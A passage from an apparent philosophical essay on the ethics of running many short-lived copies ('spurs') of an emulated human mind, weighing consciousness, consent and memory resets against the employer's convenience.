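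If spurs are conscious and each is a separate individual, Ruth's employer kills a thousand people every morning to save on hardware. Bostrom's argument that running the same mind twice produces two experiences supports counting each spur separately. Caplan doubts that ems would be conscious, and says that if they weren't, they would feel no more pain than paper in a shredder. One of his readers asks which part of a human mind he would leave out to get one that works just as well without consciousness. Nobody knows how to settle whether ems would be conscious, so an employer who relied on Caplan's view would be putting the spurs at serious risk.

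A defender of spurs could say that they agreed to the arrangement and would not have existed without it. The same hardware could run one em continuously for about six weeks or a thousand spurs for an hour each, and the total amount of experience would be the same. But Ruth agreed before the copying, and the spur who has to end may no longer share her reasons. If the market copies only people who agree, nearly every em will have agreed, so their agreement does not show that the practice is harmless. An employer could ask each spur again shortly before it was due to end and archive any who refused. This would offer little protection if the firm had searched Ruth's saved states for one whose copies always say yes.

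Another objection to resetting an em applies even if a spur loses only the memory of an hour. Suppose a spur realises at ten to nine that the contracts she is checking are part of a fraud, or that the work is making her miserable. Ten minutes later that knowledge is gone, and the next day a thousand more copies start work as willingly as she did. Human workers who discover such things can warn others, organise or leave. Spurs could do something similar only if they could leave the surviving Ruth messages that their employer could not delete.
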